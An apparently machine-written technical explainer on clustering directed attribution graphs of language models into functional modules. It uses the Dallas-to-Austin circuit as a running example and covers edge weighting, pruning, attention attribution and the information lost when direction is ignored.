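# Finding functional modules in language models by clustering directed graphs

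## Language models as directed graphs, and what a module could be

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. When the network is a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, they often draw its computation as a graph. Each node is a small part of the network, and an arrow from one node to another shows how strongly the first influences the second. These graphs quickly become too large to read. Network scientists have spent decades developing methods for dividing large graphs into groups, known as clustering or community detection. Researchers can run these methods on a model's graph in the hope that the groups are working parts, such as a set of neurons that retrieves the name of a state or one that prepares the model to name a capital city. Whether the groups are working parts depends on how researchers draw the graph, what the method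 counts as a group, and what happens to the model when they switch a group off.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions using attention heads that work in parallel, each reading from earlier positions and writing to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. It has thousands of neurons, each of which produces a single number called its activation.

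Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after a layer as the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output. Because each block only adds to the stream, a neuron in layer 3 can directly influence one in layer 20, so the graph can have an edge between them. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

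Neurons are the natural choice of node, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suspect that models have more concepts to represent than neurons to represent them with. They therefore train a second network to imitate the MLP blocks using far more components, only a few of which are active at any time. These components are called learned features, and many of them match a concept that a person can name. Arora and colleagues doubt that the extra network is necessary, because with a better way of measuring influence they got graphs of plain neurons about as compact as graphs of learned features. A clustering algorithm runs the same way on either, so this report uses "unit" for whatever serves as a node, whether a neuron, a feature, an attention head or the state of one token at one layer.

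In a directed graph, each edge has a source and a target, and an edge can run from A to B whether or not one runs from B to A. The adjacency matrix stores the graph as a square table. The entry in row i, column j is the weight of the edge from node i to node j, or zero if there is none. Work on language models uses two kinds of directed graph. An attribution graph is specific to a single prompt, and its weights, which researchers usually compute from the model's gradients, measure how much each active unit contributed to later units and to the output. An activation-flow graph records how strongly signal passes between components or token states, whether or not anyone has linked that signal to a particular output.

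Attribution graphs are feed-forward. In Ameisen and colleagues' construction, a feature receives edges only from earlier layers, and only from the same or earlier token positions, so no path returns to its starting point. The graph for one short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after pruning the unimportant parts.

A circuit is the sparse subgraph of the model's graph that carries out the behaviour in question. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. To check whether a set of units matters, researchers ablate the units by fixing their activations at zero, or at their average over some body of text, then run the rest of the model as usual and look at what changes. Using zero is simpler, but it can push the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

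### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the model first identifies the state as Texas and then finds its capital, or has just memorised the answer. They traced the attribution graph, looked at the texts on which each feature is active, and grouped features with related meanings and similar roles by hand. Each group is called a supernode, and the researcher treats it as one node.

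In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a supernode of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate another supernode, "say a capital", whose features push the model towards naming a capital. Together, these two supernodes raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a third supernode, "say Austin". An edge also runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin", so the graph contains a shortcut as well as the two-step route through Texas.

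All this describes the imitation network, which is only a stand-in for Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the real model, using the groups and labels they had already chosen. They used inhibition, which is stronger than ablation because it sets a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, while inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. In the most convincing experiment, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

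How typical is this? Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. But the Dallas circuit itself has held up well under different tools:

- In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for the prompt and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the supernodes found in Claude. Scaling the activations of a group up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".
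- Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 prompts of this type for Google's Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Using a language model to do the grouping, they found a supernode for the middle step in 97. Suppressing it made the correct answer less likely.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) has a trace of the prompt in Gemma-2 2B with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, which shows the specific heads involved, a detail missing from the feature graphs.

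*MicroLens* (2026) swaps Texas for California at the Dallas token in layer 21, which again changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Texas is just as readable from the model's activations at another token, but swapping it there leaves the answer as "Austin". So a group of units can represent Texas without affecting the answer.

That is a reason to distinguish communities from modules. A community is any group of nodes that a clustering algorithm returns, before anyone has tested its function. A module is a community that has passed causal tests of doing an identifiable job. The Texas supernode in Claude doesn't quite fit either definition, because it has passed a causal test but was grouped by people reading feature descriptions. Ideally, an algorithm would find groups like it. Grouping by hand is also slow. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to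 two researcher-hours. In 15 graphs annotated by people, the average was between six and seven supernodes per graph, with about five features in each. Automatic pipelines, such as the one in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), now do this step as well.

### Dense, sticky or alike

Network scientists don't agree on what a clustering algorithm should count as a group. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Different approaches to community detection* that the field uses one name for several different problems, and that an algorithm that is right for one can be wrong for another. Three ideas of a module matter for language models.

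The most familiar definition of a module is based on density: a module is a set of nodes, like a circle of friends, with more edge weight among themselves than one would expect and less to everything else. A closely related problem is cutting a graph into parts of similar size with as few edges as possible between them, which goes back to engineers laying out electronic circuits.

A group can also be defined by flow. Suppose a walker moves from node to node, choosing among the outgoing edges at random in proportion to their weight. A group is then a region where the walker tends to stay for a while after entering. Flow can reveal differences that don't show up in a count of links. Rosvall and colleagues give the example of US air travel, where Las Vegas and Atlanta are both major hubs by passenger numbers, but people flying into Las Vegas mostly end their journeys there, while people flying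 into Atlanta mostly change planes.

The remaining idea is to group nodes by role. Nodes belong together if they receive from the same sources and send to the same targets, even if they don't link to each other. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis (2013), in *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks*, give the example of two competing companies' websites. The same pages link to both sites, and both link to the same pages, but neither links to the other. Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues (2016), in *The many facets of community detection in complex networks*, use a bipartite graph, whose nodes form two sets with edges only between the sets. This graph has two communities by role but none by density.

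Grouping an undirected graph by density or by flow gives largely the same result, because a random walker tends to stay in densely linked regions. In directed graphs, the two methods can give different groups. Rosvall and colleagues show this on a small network of one-way rings, with heavier links between the rings than within them. A walker stays within a ring for three steps on average, but within a group from the densest division for only 2.4. Modularity, a common density score where higher is better, is 0.25 for the rings and 0.50 for the dense groups. The map equation counts the bits per step needed to describe the walk, so lower is better. By this measure the rings score better, at 2.67 against 4.13 for the dense groups.

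A feed-forward graph has no cycles, so a walker "stays" in a group of units only in the sense that it takes many steps to leave. Grouping units by density can still give different modules from grouping them by flow. A chain of ten units, each feeding only the next, is sparse, with 9 of 45 possible edges, but a walker that enters at the first unit must pass through all the others before it leaves. Two successive layers of ten units, with every unit in the first feeding every unit in the second, are dense, with 100 of 190 possible edges, but a walker crosses them in a single step.

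Grouping units by role differs even more from grouping them by density, because units in the same layer cannot feed one another. If ten features in one layer all detect Texas and all promote Austin, they have the same role but no edges between them. A method that rewards internal edges would group them only through the neighbours they share.

The neurons in a real supernode need not share exactly the same inputs and outputs. The two Texas neurons that Arora and colleagues picked out in Llama are in layers 6 and 21. The layer 21 neuron can receive input from the layers in between, which the layer 6 neuron cannot, and the layer 6 neuron could itself feed the layer 21 neuron. Sharing inputs and outputs therefore has to be a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much similarity is enough.

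### A toy graph with two rival divisions

The disagreement can be worked out by hand on a simplified Dallas circuit. The circuit has seven nodes: the tokens Dallas and capital, two Texas features T1 and T2, two "say a capital" features S1 and S2, and the output Austin. Dallas feeds T1 and T2, capital feeds S1 and S2, and all four features feed Austin, which makes eight edges, each with weight 1. The circuit omits the shortcut, the "say Austin" features and the contribution of the word "state". In the adjacency matrix below, rows are sources and columns are targets.

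| | Dallas | capital | T1 | T2 | S1 | S2 | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Austin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the nodes in order of layer, every non-zero entry lies above the diagonal. That is what feed-forward looks like in matrix form.

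There are two sensible ways to split the graph. The pathway division, {Dallas, T1, T2} and {capital, S1, S2, Austin}, follows the two lines of computation, one that determines the state and one that determines that the answer should be a capital. Because the graph is symmetric, Austin would fit equally well in the Dallas group. The role division groups T1 with T2 and S1 with S2, and leaves Dallas, capital and Austin each on their own. Of the two, the role division corresponds to the hand-made supernodes.

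The pathway division does better by density, with six of the eight edges inside its groups, compared with none for the role division. It also does better by flow. A walker that starts at either token with equal chance always takes two steps. On average, three out of four steps stay within a group under the pathway division, while every step changes group under the role division.

The ranking reverses when the groups are judged by role. T1 and T2 share their only source and their only target, and so do S1 and S2, whereas the pathway group {Dallas, T1, T2} combines a node that has no inputs with two that have them. Finding the role groups requires comparing both inputs and outputs. The rows for T1, T2, S1 and S2 are identical, so a method that compared only outputs would merge all four features into one group. The Texas and "say a capital" features differ only in their columns, which record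 inputs.

The inhibition experiments in Claude gave some support to both divisions, so it would be wrong to call either the true one. Inhibiting the Dallas features affected the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, as we would expect of separate pathways. The swap to California worked by replacing only the Texas features, as we would expect if they formed a group with a single role.

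Ablation doesn't automatically settle the matter either. Suppose each feature in the toy graph passes on what it receives, so that Austin gets a total input of 4. Silencing T1 and T2 cuts that to 2. So does silencing Dallas, either alone or together with T1 and T2. We therefore can't tell the Texas pair from the whole Dallas pathway by measuring only the output. Lindsey and colleagues could say more about Claude because they also measured the features in between and replaced Texas with another state.

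## Turning a forward pass into a weighted graph

Every edge in the toy circuit had weight 1. In a real model, researchers have to calculate the weights, and their choices affect which groups a clustering algorithm can find. Many attribution graphs follow the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025.

### From prompt to edges

A forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) isn't linear. If a neuron's activation depends on the product of two inputs, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing some nonlinear parts of the model and freezing others, so that only addition and multiplication by constants remain between one feature and the next.

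The first step replaces the MLP blocks with an imitation network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in the transcoder takes the dot product of the residual stream at one layer with a list of numbers, its encoder vector. If the result exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer, in proportion to its decoder vectors. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Simpler per-layer transcoders add only to the output of their own layer.

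The model with the transcoder swapped in is called the replacement model, and it only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the denominators that rescale the residual stream before each block. The local replacement model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt, but not on others.

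The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t then has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a gradient, the amount by which t's input would rise if s's activation rose by one. The gradient counts every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, because those already appear in the graph as paths of several edges. A source with activation 2 and gradient 1.5 gives an edge of weight 3. If t's other incoming edges are 1 and −2, its total input is 2. For two features at the same token position, *Circuit Insights* (2025) splits the direct weight into the source's activation, which changes with the prompt, and the dot product of the source's decoder with the target's encoder, which doesn't.

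These direct effects are exact for the linearised model. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with per-layer transcoders, notes that direct effects miss any influence a feature has by changing where the model attends.

### Error nodes

Researchers represent the differences they add back as error nodes, which send edges to later nodes but receive none. Sometimes error nodes dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't follow the refusal back to its source.

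There is no obviously right way to cluster error nodes. Each one combines whatever the features missed, so it may belong with several groups. Error nodes also have no inputs, so a method that compares inputs cannot place them. Deleting all the error nodes makes the remaining inputs look complete when they are not.

Correcting the errors makes the local replacement model's output match the original's, but doesn't guarantee that both models use the same mechanism. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as sparsified versions of the model's own neurons. But when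 the transcoders replaced the whole model, the predictions differed more from the original's than with any of the neuron versions.

### Pruning as a walk back from the output

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before anyone looks at it. They replace every weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming weights by their total so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, rows are targets and columns are sources, the reverse of the toy table. A[t, s] is the share of t's input that comes from s.

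Multiplying A by itself gives A², whose entries add up the strengths of all two-step paths, and A³ does the same for three steps. The total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The formula holds because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The graph has no cycles, so the powers of A reach zero after a limited number of steps and the inverse always exists.

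This is a random walk run backwards. Each row sums to 1, so we can read its entries as probabilities. A walker starts at the output and at each step moves to one of the current node's sources, with probability equal to that source's share. The walk stops at a token or error node, since these have no sources. A walk can't visit a node twice, so B[t, s] is the probability that a walk from t passes through s. A node's influence score is the average of this probability over the output tokens in the graph, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

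In the toy circuit, the walker moves from Austin to each of the four features with probability 1/4, so Dallas and capital each score 1/2. Suppose T1 receives 3 from an error node in addition to the 1 from Dallas. Three quarters of the walks that reach T1 then end at the error node. Dallas drops to 5/16, the error node scores 3/16, and capital stays at 1/2.

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the prompt's tokens, which is the probability that the walk doesn't end at an error node. The score is 13/16 in the toy example. In their graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

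The main text averages the rows of B that belong to output tokens, which means multiplying B by the output weights from the left, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix multiplies from the right. As printed, it would calculate the influence of the outputs on everything else, which is zero for every node because outputs have no outgoing edges. The pseudocode's edge-pruning function also returns unsigned, normalised weights, so the signs are lost before clustering, which an implementer might not notice.

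To prune, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share times its target's influence, and keep 98% in the same way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary, and a different threshold gives a very different graph to cluster. For one prompt about an acronym, they report:

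| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the fraction of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counting as errors.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence scores by ablating every feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. Their perturbation experiments held attention patterns fixed, which nearly guarantees that predicted and measured direct effects agree, so the results are mainly evidence about effects that take several steps.

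### Other ways to weight an edge

Graphs of plain neurons can be built without a transcoder, but they require reliable gradients. The most direct way to measure a component's effect is activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value from another prompt and records the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient of the output, but in deep models the estimates can be useless. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested attribution patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects measured by activation patching.

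Their alternative, relevance patching, keeps the formula but changes the gradient. It treats attention weights, normalisation denominators and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, so that credit isn't counted twice. This raised the correlation on the same test to 0.956. Arora and colleagues use these rules for their neuron graphs. An edge's weight is the source neuron's activation times the gradient of the target neuron's activation, with the gradient blocked at the MLP blocks in between. The graph has no error nodes because its neurons are part of the model itself, but omitting neurons below the cut-off still leaves gaps.

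*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) considers whether to block the gradient when scoring individual neurons, and finds no unbiased option. Blocking undervalues neurons that work through later MLP blocks, while letting the gradient through can credit both an early neuron and a later one for the same effect. For clustering, blocking seems clearly better. Without it, any two units joined by a path also get a direct edge. The chain of ten units with 9 edges would become a graph with all 45, and the pattern of edges would no longer show that it had been a chain.

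Other researchers build one graph for a whole task and use larger parts of the model as nodes. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) describe a graph in which every attention head and MLP block has an edge to every later one. A task pairs clean inputs such as "The keys on the cabinet" with corrupted ones such as "The key on the cabinet". Edge attribution patching weights each edge by multiplying the change in the source node's output between the two inputs by the gradient of the task score with respect to the target node's input. This weight therefore estimates an effect on the final answer, whereas a weight in Ameisen and colleagues' graph measures an effect on the next node.

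*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns a graph of features into a graph of token states by summing the attributions between all the features at one position and layer and all those at another. In graphs from Llama 3 8B, correct answers to questions about retrieved documents had longer paths and flow less concentrated on a single node than wrong answers did. Summing is convenient for long prompts, but it merges all features that share a position and layer, so clustering could not separate a Texas feature from an unrelated one in the same place.

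Edge weights can also be computed without a prompt. The dot product of one feature's decoders with another's encoder, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, depends only on the trained network. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all pairs have some virtual weight, and many of the largest positive weights belonged to pairs that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues filter out such pairs by multiplying each virtual weight by the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. This correction can raise the rank of tiny weights between features that are often active together. It also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it.

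Co-activation alone has no direction, because the number of cases in which both units are active is the same for A with B as for B with A. If we know which unit is in the earlier layer, we know which one could have influenced the other, but not whether it did. Researchers have clustered both co-activation graphs and graphs built from weights alone.

| Graph | Nodes | What an edge measures | Data |
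|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Features, tokens, error nodes, outputs | Part of the target's input due to the source | One prompt |
| Neuron attribution | Neurons, tokens, outputs | Part of the target's activation due to the source | One prompt |
| Edge attribution patching | Attention heads, MLP blocks | Estimated effect on the task score | Pairs of prompts |
| Token states | One position at one layer | Summed feature attributions | One prompt |
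| Virtual weights | Features | Fit between decoder and encoder | None |
| Co-activation | Neurons or features | How often both are active | Many texts |

### Choices that change the groups

Many edges have negative weights. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for basketball raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Taking absolute values makes these features look close to both answers. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this but loses the information that the features suppress "football". A researcher can keep that information by making one graph of positive edges and another of negative ones, but the clustering method must then accept two graphs. Absolute values also distort each source's share of a feature's input. If a feature receives 3 and −2, its net input is 1, but 40% of its normalised input is attributed to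 the source that suppresses it. Ameisen and colleagues want the members of a supernode to push later nodes in the same direction, and an unsigned graph can't show whether they do.

Even a signed graph misses some inhibition, since it normally includes only active features. For example, when Claude sees a familiar name, features for that name suppress its "can't answer" features. Their being inactive affects the answer, but they don't appear in the graph.

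**Normalisation.** Suppose a source contributes 8 to feature X and 2 to feature Y. X also gets 32 from other sources, and Y gets nothing else. Normalising by source gives weights of 0.8 to X and 0.2 to Y, so the source seems to belong with X. Normalising by target gives 0.2 to X and 1 to Y, so it seems to belong with Y.

For learned features, normalising by target first keeps an arbitrary scale from affecting the weights. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoders doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it doubles the feature's incoming edges and leaves its outgoing edges the same. This changes the shares of a source's output, so a clustering based on those shares partly reflects the arbitrary scale. The shares of a target's input don't change. Multiplying each target-normalised share by the target's influence, as the edge-pruning step does, gives the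 probability that the backward walk crosses that edge. The total probability entering each feature equals the total leaving it, so the same weights can describe a walk in either direction.

Some studies use a simpler pruning rule than influence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed value. This rule still has the scale problem, and it can keep strong edges that have little influence on the output. Pruning by influence removes those edges, but it keeps only what influences one chosen output. A group of units that helps produce a word three tokens later may therefore be removed before clustering starts.

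One reason to average graphs over many prompts is that the graph of a single prompt may contain groups that appear in no other. But averaging needs the same units to recur, and often they don't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An edge that is positive on some prompts and negative on others can also cancel out in the average. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues average the similarity of two neurons only over prompts where both survive pruning. This keeps pairs that rarely occur together from looking unrelated, but if both neurons survive on only one prompt, their whole score comes from that prompt.

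Treating a feature at two token positions as one node makes the graph smaller, but it can create paths that never existed. If f feeds g at the third token and g feeds h at the seventh, the merged graph has a path from f to h. Keeping only the final position can omit important nodes. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found that the first-layer neuron contributing most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time. They also found that most of the input attribution of neurons in later layers goes to the marker that opens every text, which they leave out of the graph. If included, it would connect to nearly everything and could pull unrelated neurons into one group.

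### Why the model attended there

Freezing attention causes the biggest omission. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the graph essentially useless for some prompts.

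*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) recovers much of the missing explanation. An attention head scores each position it could read by comparing a query, calculated from the current position, with a key from that position. Before the model turns the scores into proportions, each score is a product of the two positions' residual streams with a fixed matrix between them. If each stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. These terms are the query-key attributions. The paper also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, called its head loading.

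In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side in roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

Another of their examples matters more for clustering. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the features that determine the answer, and the differences between these inputs don't explain why the answers differ. The heads that carry the edges do clearly differ: one set responds when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. Changing the colour features that these heads read was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The original feature graph doesn't include the heads, so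 clustering it could miss the groups that determine the answer.

The repair is partial. The attributions explain a head's score for one position, but attention also depends on the scores of other positions, and there is no automatic way yet to find out why those were lower. Kamath and colleagues also had to use residual stream features instead of transcoder features to keep the number of paths through successive heads from exploding. As a result, the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear. Finally, the usual clustering methods accept only edges between two nodes, but a query-key attribution involves a query feature, a key feature and the connection that their match enables.

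One option is to represent attention itself as nodes. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention heads with a larger number of simpler units that each write in a single direction. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined such units with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that each attention unit in these graphs comes with a list of the features and feature pairs that made it attend. The contributions of single features could serve as ordinary edges for clustering, but the graph would then no longer show which query feature matched which key feature.

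Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In ten pruned attribution graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. That leaves far fewer connections to explain, but any modules clustering found would belong to the retrained model.

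## What is lost when direction is ignored

Many clustering algorithms accept only undirected graphs, whose edges have no direction. To use such an algorithm on an attribution graph, researchers first have to symmetrise the graph, most simply by adding its adjacency matrix A to the transpose Aᵀ. The transpose reverses every edge, so each entry of the sum is the total weight between two nodes in both directions. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis describe ignoring direction as the most common approach, and often an unsatisfactory one. In a citation graph, for example, an edge represents one paper's endorsement of another, and symmetrisation makes that endorsement appear mutual.

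Ignoring direction is attractive because it gives a symmetric matrix, which is much easier to work with. Spectral methods find groups from a matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. The directed matrix of a feed-forward graph is very different, because all its eigenvalues are zero whatever the weights.

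Symmetrising a directed graph can change its clusters a good deal. *Hermitian matrices for clustering directed graphs* (2019) gives an example using data on migration within the United States. Clusters from the symmetrised matrix largely follow state boundaries. When the matrix keeps direction, the clusters follow state boundaries much less, and most of the migration between some pairs of clusters goes one way.

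### The two parts of a directed graph

Any square matrix A is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part K:

S = (A + Aᵀ)/2  and  K = (A − Aᵀ)/2

The adjacency matrix A is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (A + Aᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. If an edge of weight 1 runs from X to Y and none runs back, the X–Y and Y–X entries are both ½ in S, but ½ and −½ in K. Reversing the edge swaps the signs in K and doesn't change S. Symmetrising the graph by adding A to its transpose gives 2S, which discards K and therefore the direction of the edge.

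The sum of the squared entries of the adjacency matrix A equals the sum for its symmetric part S plus the sum for its antisymmetric part K. In an attribution graph, no two nodes have edges in both directions, so an edge of weight w contributes w²/2 to each part. Symmetrisation keeps only S and therefore discards exactly half of the squared weight.

A single matrix can also represent both connection and direction. *Hierarchical Clustering and Signal Denoising on Digraphs* (2026) uses α(A + Aᵀ) + iβ(A − Aᵀ), where i is the square root of −1 and the user chooses the weights α for connection and β for direction. Setting β to zero gives ordinary symmetrisation.

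### The orientation-blindness theorem

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) gives the most explicit account of what is lost in language models when edge direction is ignored. It studies a single attention head, not an attribution graph. The head is represented as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose weights are how much each token attends to each other token. Dahlem et al. rescale these weights so that heavily attended tokens don't dominate, and call the resulting matrix M. Several published methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) use the eigenvalues or singular values of matrices like M. The singular values of M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM.

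The theorem concerns any measure that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. Such a measure has the same value for M and Mᵀ, so it can't show which way information flows. Dahlem and colleagues call such a measure orientation-blind.

The proof is short. M and Mᵀ have the same symmetric part, because (M + Mᵀ)/2 doesn't depend on which of the two comes first. For the singular values, put M and its transpose into a larger symmetric matrix:

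H(M) = [ 0  M ; Mᵀ  0 ]

For a square M, the eigenvalues of H(M) are the singular values of M, each with a plus and a minus sign. Swapping the first half of the rows and columns of H(M) with the second half gives H(Mᵀ). Reordering the nodes of a graph does not change its eigenvalues, so M and Mᵀ have the same singular values. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that this algebra is classical, and their contribution is to show that it applies to existing detectors.

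The kind of measure used matters a lot for clustering. Dahlem and colleagues also prove that all the measures unaffected by reversal, taken together, determine M completely except for whether it is M or Mᵀ, which is a single yes-or-no fact about the whole graph. Clustering doesn't require that fact, because some researchers put sources in rows and others put them in columns, and the groups shouldn't depend on the convention.

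Using only the symmetric part loses far more, because it loses the direction of each edge separately. The toy Dallas circuit has eight edges, each of which could point either way, so 2⁸ = 256 directed graphs have the same symmetric part, and 196 of them contain no cycles. The symmetric part also doesn't distinguish one-way links from mutual ones, since it is the same for an edge of weight 1 from X to Y as for two edges of weight ½ in opposite directions. The singular values of the adjacency matrix do differ, and are 1 and 0 for the single edge and ½ and ½ for the pair.

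Dahlem and colleagues also put a limit on how strongly any reasonably smooth measure can respond to a reversal. Write ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of M's squared entries, and suppose that a measure F changes by at most L for each unit of change in the matrix. M and Mᵀ differ by 2K, so

|F(M) − F(Mᵀ)| ≤ 2L‖K‖

The asymmetry coefficient G is ‖K‖/‖M‖, which is 0 for a symmetric matrix. When G is close to 0, reversing the graph can hardly change F, at least among matrices of similar size. G is the same for M and Mᵀ, so it measures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction.

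G is not useful for attribution graphs. Half of the squared weight in every such graph is in K, so G is always 1/√2, or about 0.71. This value can't be used to distinguish one graph from another, and it is too large for the bound to be reassuring.

### Asymmetry and hallucinations

Dahlem and colleagues used three hallucination benchmarks to test whether the information a measure provably leaves out is useful. They gave each model a question and a correct or hallucinated answer from the benchmark, rather than having the model generate one. They then ran one forward pass and computed their measures for every attention head.

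Two of the three measures describe what the paper calls capacity, meaning how easily information can spread between tokens. These are conductance, which is low when the tokens split into two groups with little attention between them, and the second-largest singular value. The third measure is G. The researchers scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. They had to correct for answer length because it alone scored 0.96 on the HaluEval benchmark. They also used the true labels to decide whether high or low values should count as a warning, so the scores reflect how much signal a measure contains rather than how well a finished detector would perform.

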